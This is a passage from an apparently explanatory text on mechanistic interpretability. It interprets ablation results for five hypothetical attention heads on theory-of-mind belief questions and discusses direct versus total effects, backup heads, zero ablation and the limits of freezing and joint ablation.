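| Total loss with zeros | 1.1 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.1 | 1.2 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 1.4 / 0.1 |

If head 1 is selective in both direct and total effect, it contributes to belief answers and not to the others, and the model can't replace most of what it contributes. This is the best evidence that ablation can give for a belief head. It still depends on the controls, because these measurements wouldn't show whether the head also serves questions about what somebody wants, or about what would have happened if Mia had left the keys alone. The head might also just copy a result that earlier components computed.

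Heads 2 and 3 look the same in an ordinary ablation study, but for different reasons. Head 2's deficit is selective only in total effect, because the head contributes equally to all three tasks and later heads compensate for its loss only on the controls. Freezing those later heads makes the selectivity disappear. The result supports the claim that the model can't answer belief questions without head 2, but contradicts the claim that head 2 is specialised for belief.

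Head 3 has no direct effect on any task. It supplies later heads with information they need for belief questions, such as the fact that Tom was out of the room. The self-repair score is negative because those heads do worse without head 3. Freezing the later heads removes the loss, and ablating them does all the damage that ablating head 3 does. Since the balanced mean would have preserved any constant signal, head 3 probably sends information that differs between the two versions of a story. The total effect is the better guide here, because a researcher who trusted only direct effects would discard part of the belief circuit. Path patching from head 3 to the later heads would confirm the route.

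Head 4 is selective for belief only in its direct effect. It supplies 1.5 of the 2.0 logits in the belief margin, but ablating it would lower belief accuracy only from 97.7% to about 95.5%, which many studies would report as no effect. Ablating the later heads alone leaves the margin unchanged, so they are backups rather than suppressors. The intact model therefore uses the belief information that head 4 carries, but it can perform almost as well without head 4.

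Head 5 appears selective for belief tasks only when its output is set to zero. Replacing the output with its mean has little effect on any task, but zeroing it makes the head look like the most important belief head of the five. Zero is probably an unusual value for this head, and something in the processing of belief stories is sensitive to it. Later belief components may rely on a constant that the head always supplies, or zero may push the model towards a wrong answer. The result is a reason to examine the head's normal range of activity, but it doesn't support the claim that the head carries beliefs.

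### Limits of the test

Freezing creates a combination of activity that no prompt produces. Suppose a head adds 1.5 to the score of "bowl" and a later head responds by subtracting 0.7. If a researcher ablates the first head and freezes the second, the second still subtracts 0.7 even though the 1.5 it was responding to is gone. The measured loss is then 1.5, although the two heads together contributed only 0.8 in the intact model. Freezing every later component prevents them all from computing anything from the abnormal stream, so the result is simple arithmetic on recorded contributions. If only a few are frozen, the rest still compute from the abnormal stream, which may have inflated the loss in Gupta and colleagues' 2.8-billion-parameter model.

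Joint ablation becomes impractical as the sets grow. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit have 67 million subsets, and there are nearly four trillion ways to choose eight of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Any method that narrows the search can miss the set that matters. Removing more heads also makes the model more likely to fail at everything. If removing 30 heads causes losses on all three tasks, a researcher learns little about the task that prompted the test. Matched control sets can reveal this problem but can't solve it, because a selective loss can't be detected once the model no longer answers any of the questions.

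Even with perfect measurements, whether the intact model uses a head and whether it can do without that head are separate questions. Edin and colleagues point out that whether to measure separate or joint effects depends on the causal question, and they illustrate this with Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would have killed him. Stopping one soldier at a time suggests that neither mattered, and only stopping both shows that they did. Heads that supply the same information at the same time are like these two soldiers. A dormant backup is like a soldier who fires only if the other one doesn't. In that case, only the first soldier's shot killed the prisoner, but he would have died without it.

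The model uses head 4 to answer belief questions, but removing that head hardly affects its performance on them. Head 2 contributes to all three tasks, though only belief performance depends on it. The direct effect and the routes through later heads are the right measures for explaining how the model answers the question about Tom, while the total effect is the right measure for predicting what the model will get wrong after losing a head.
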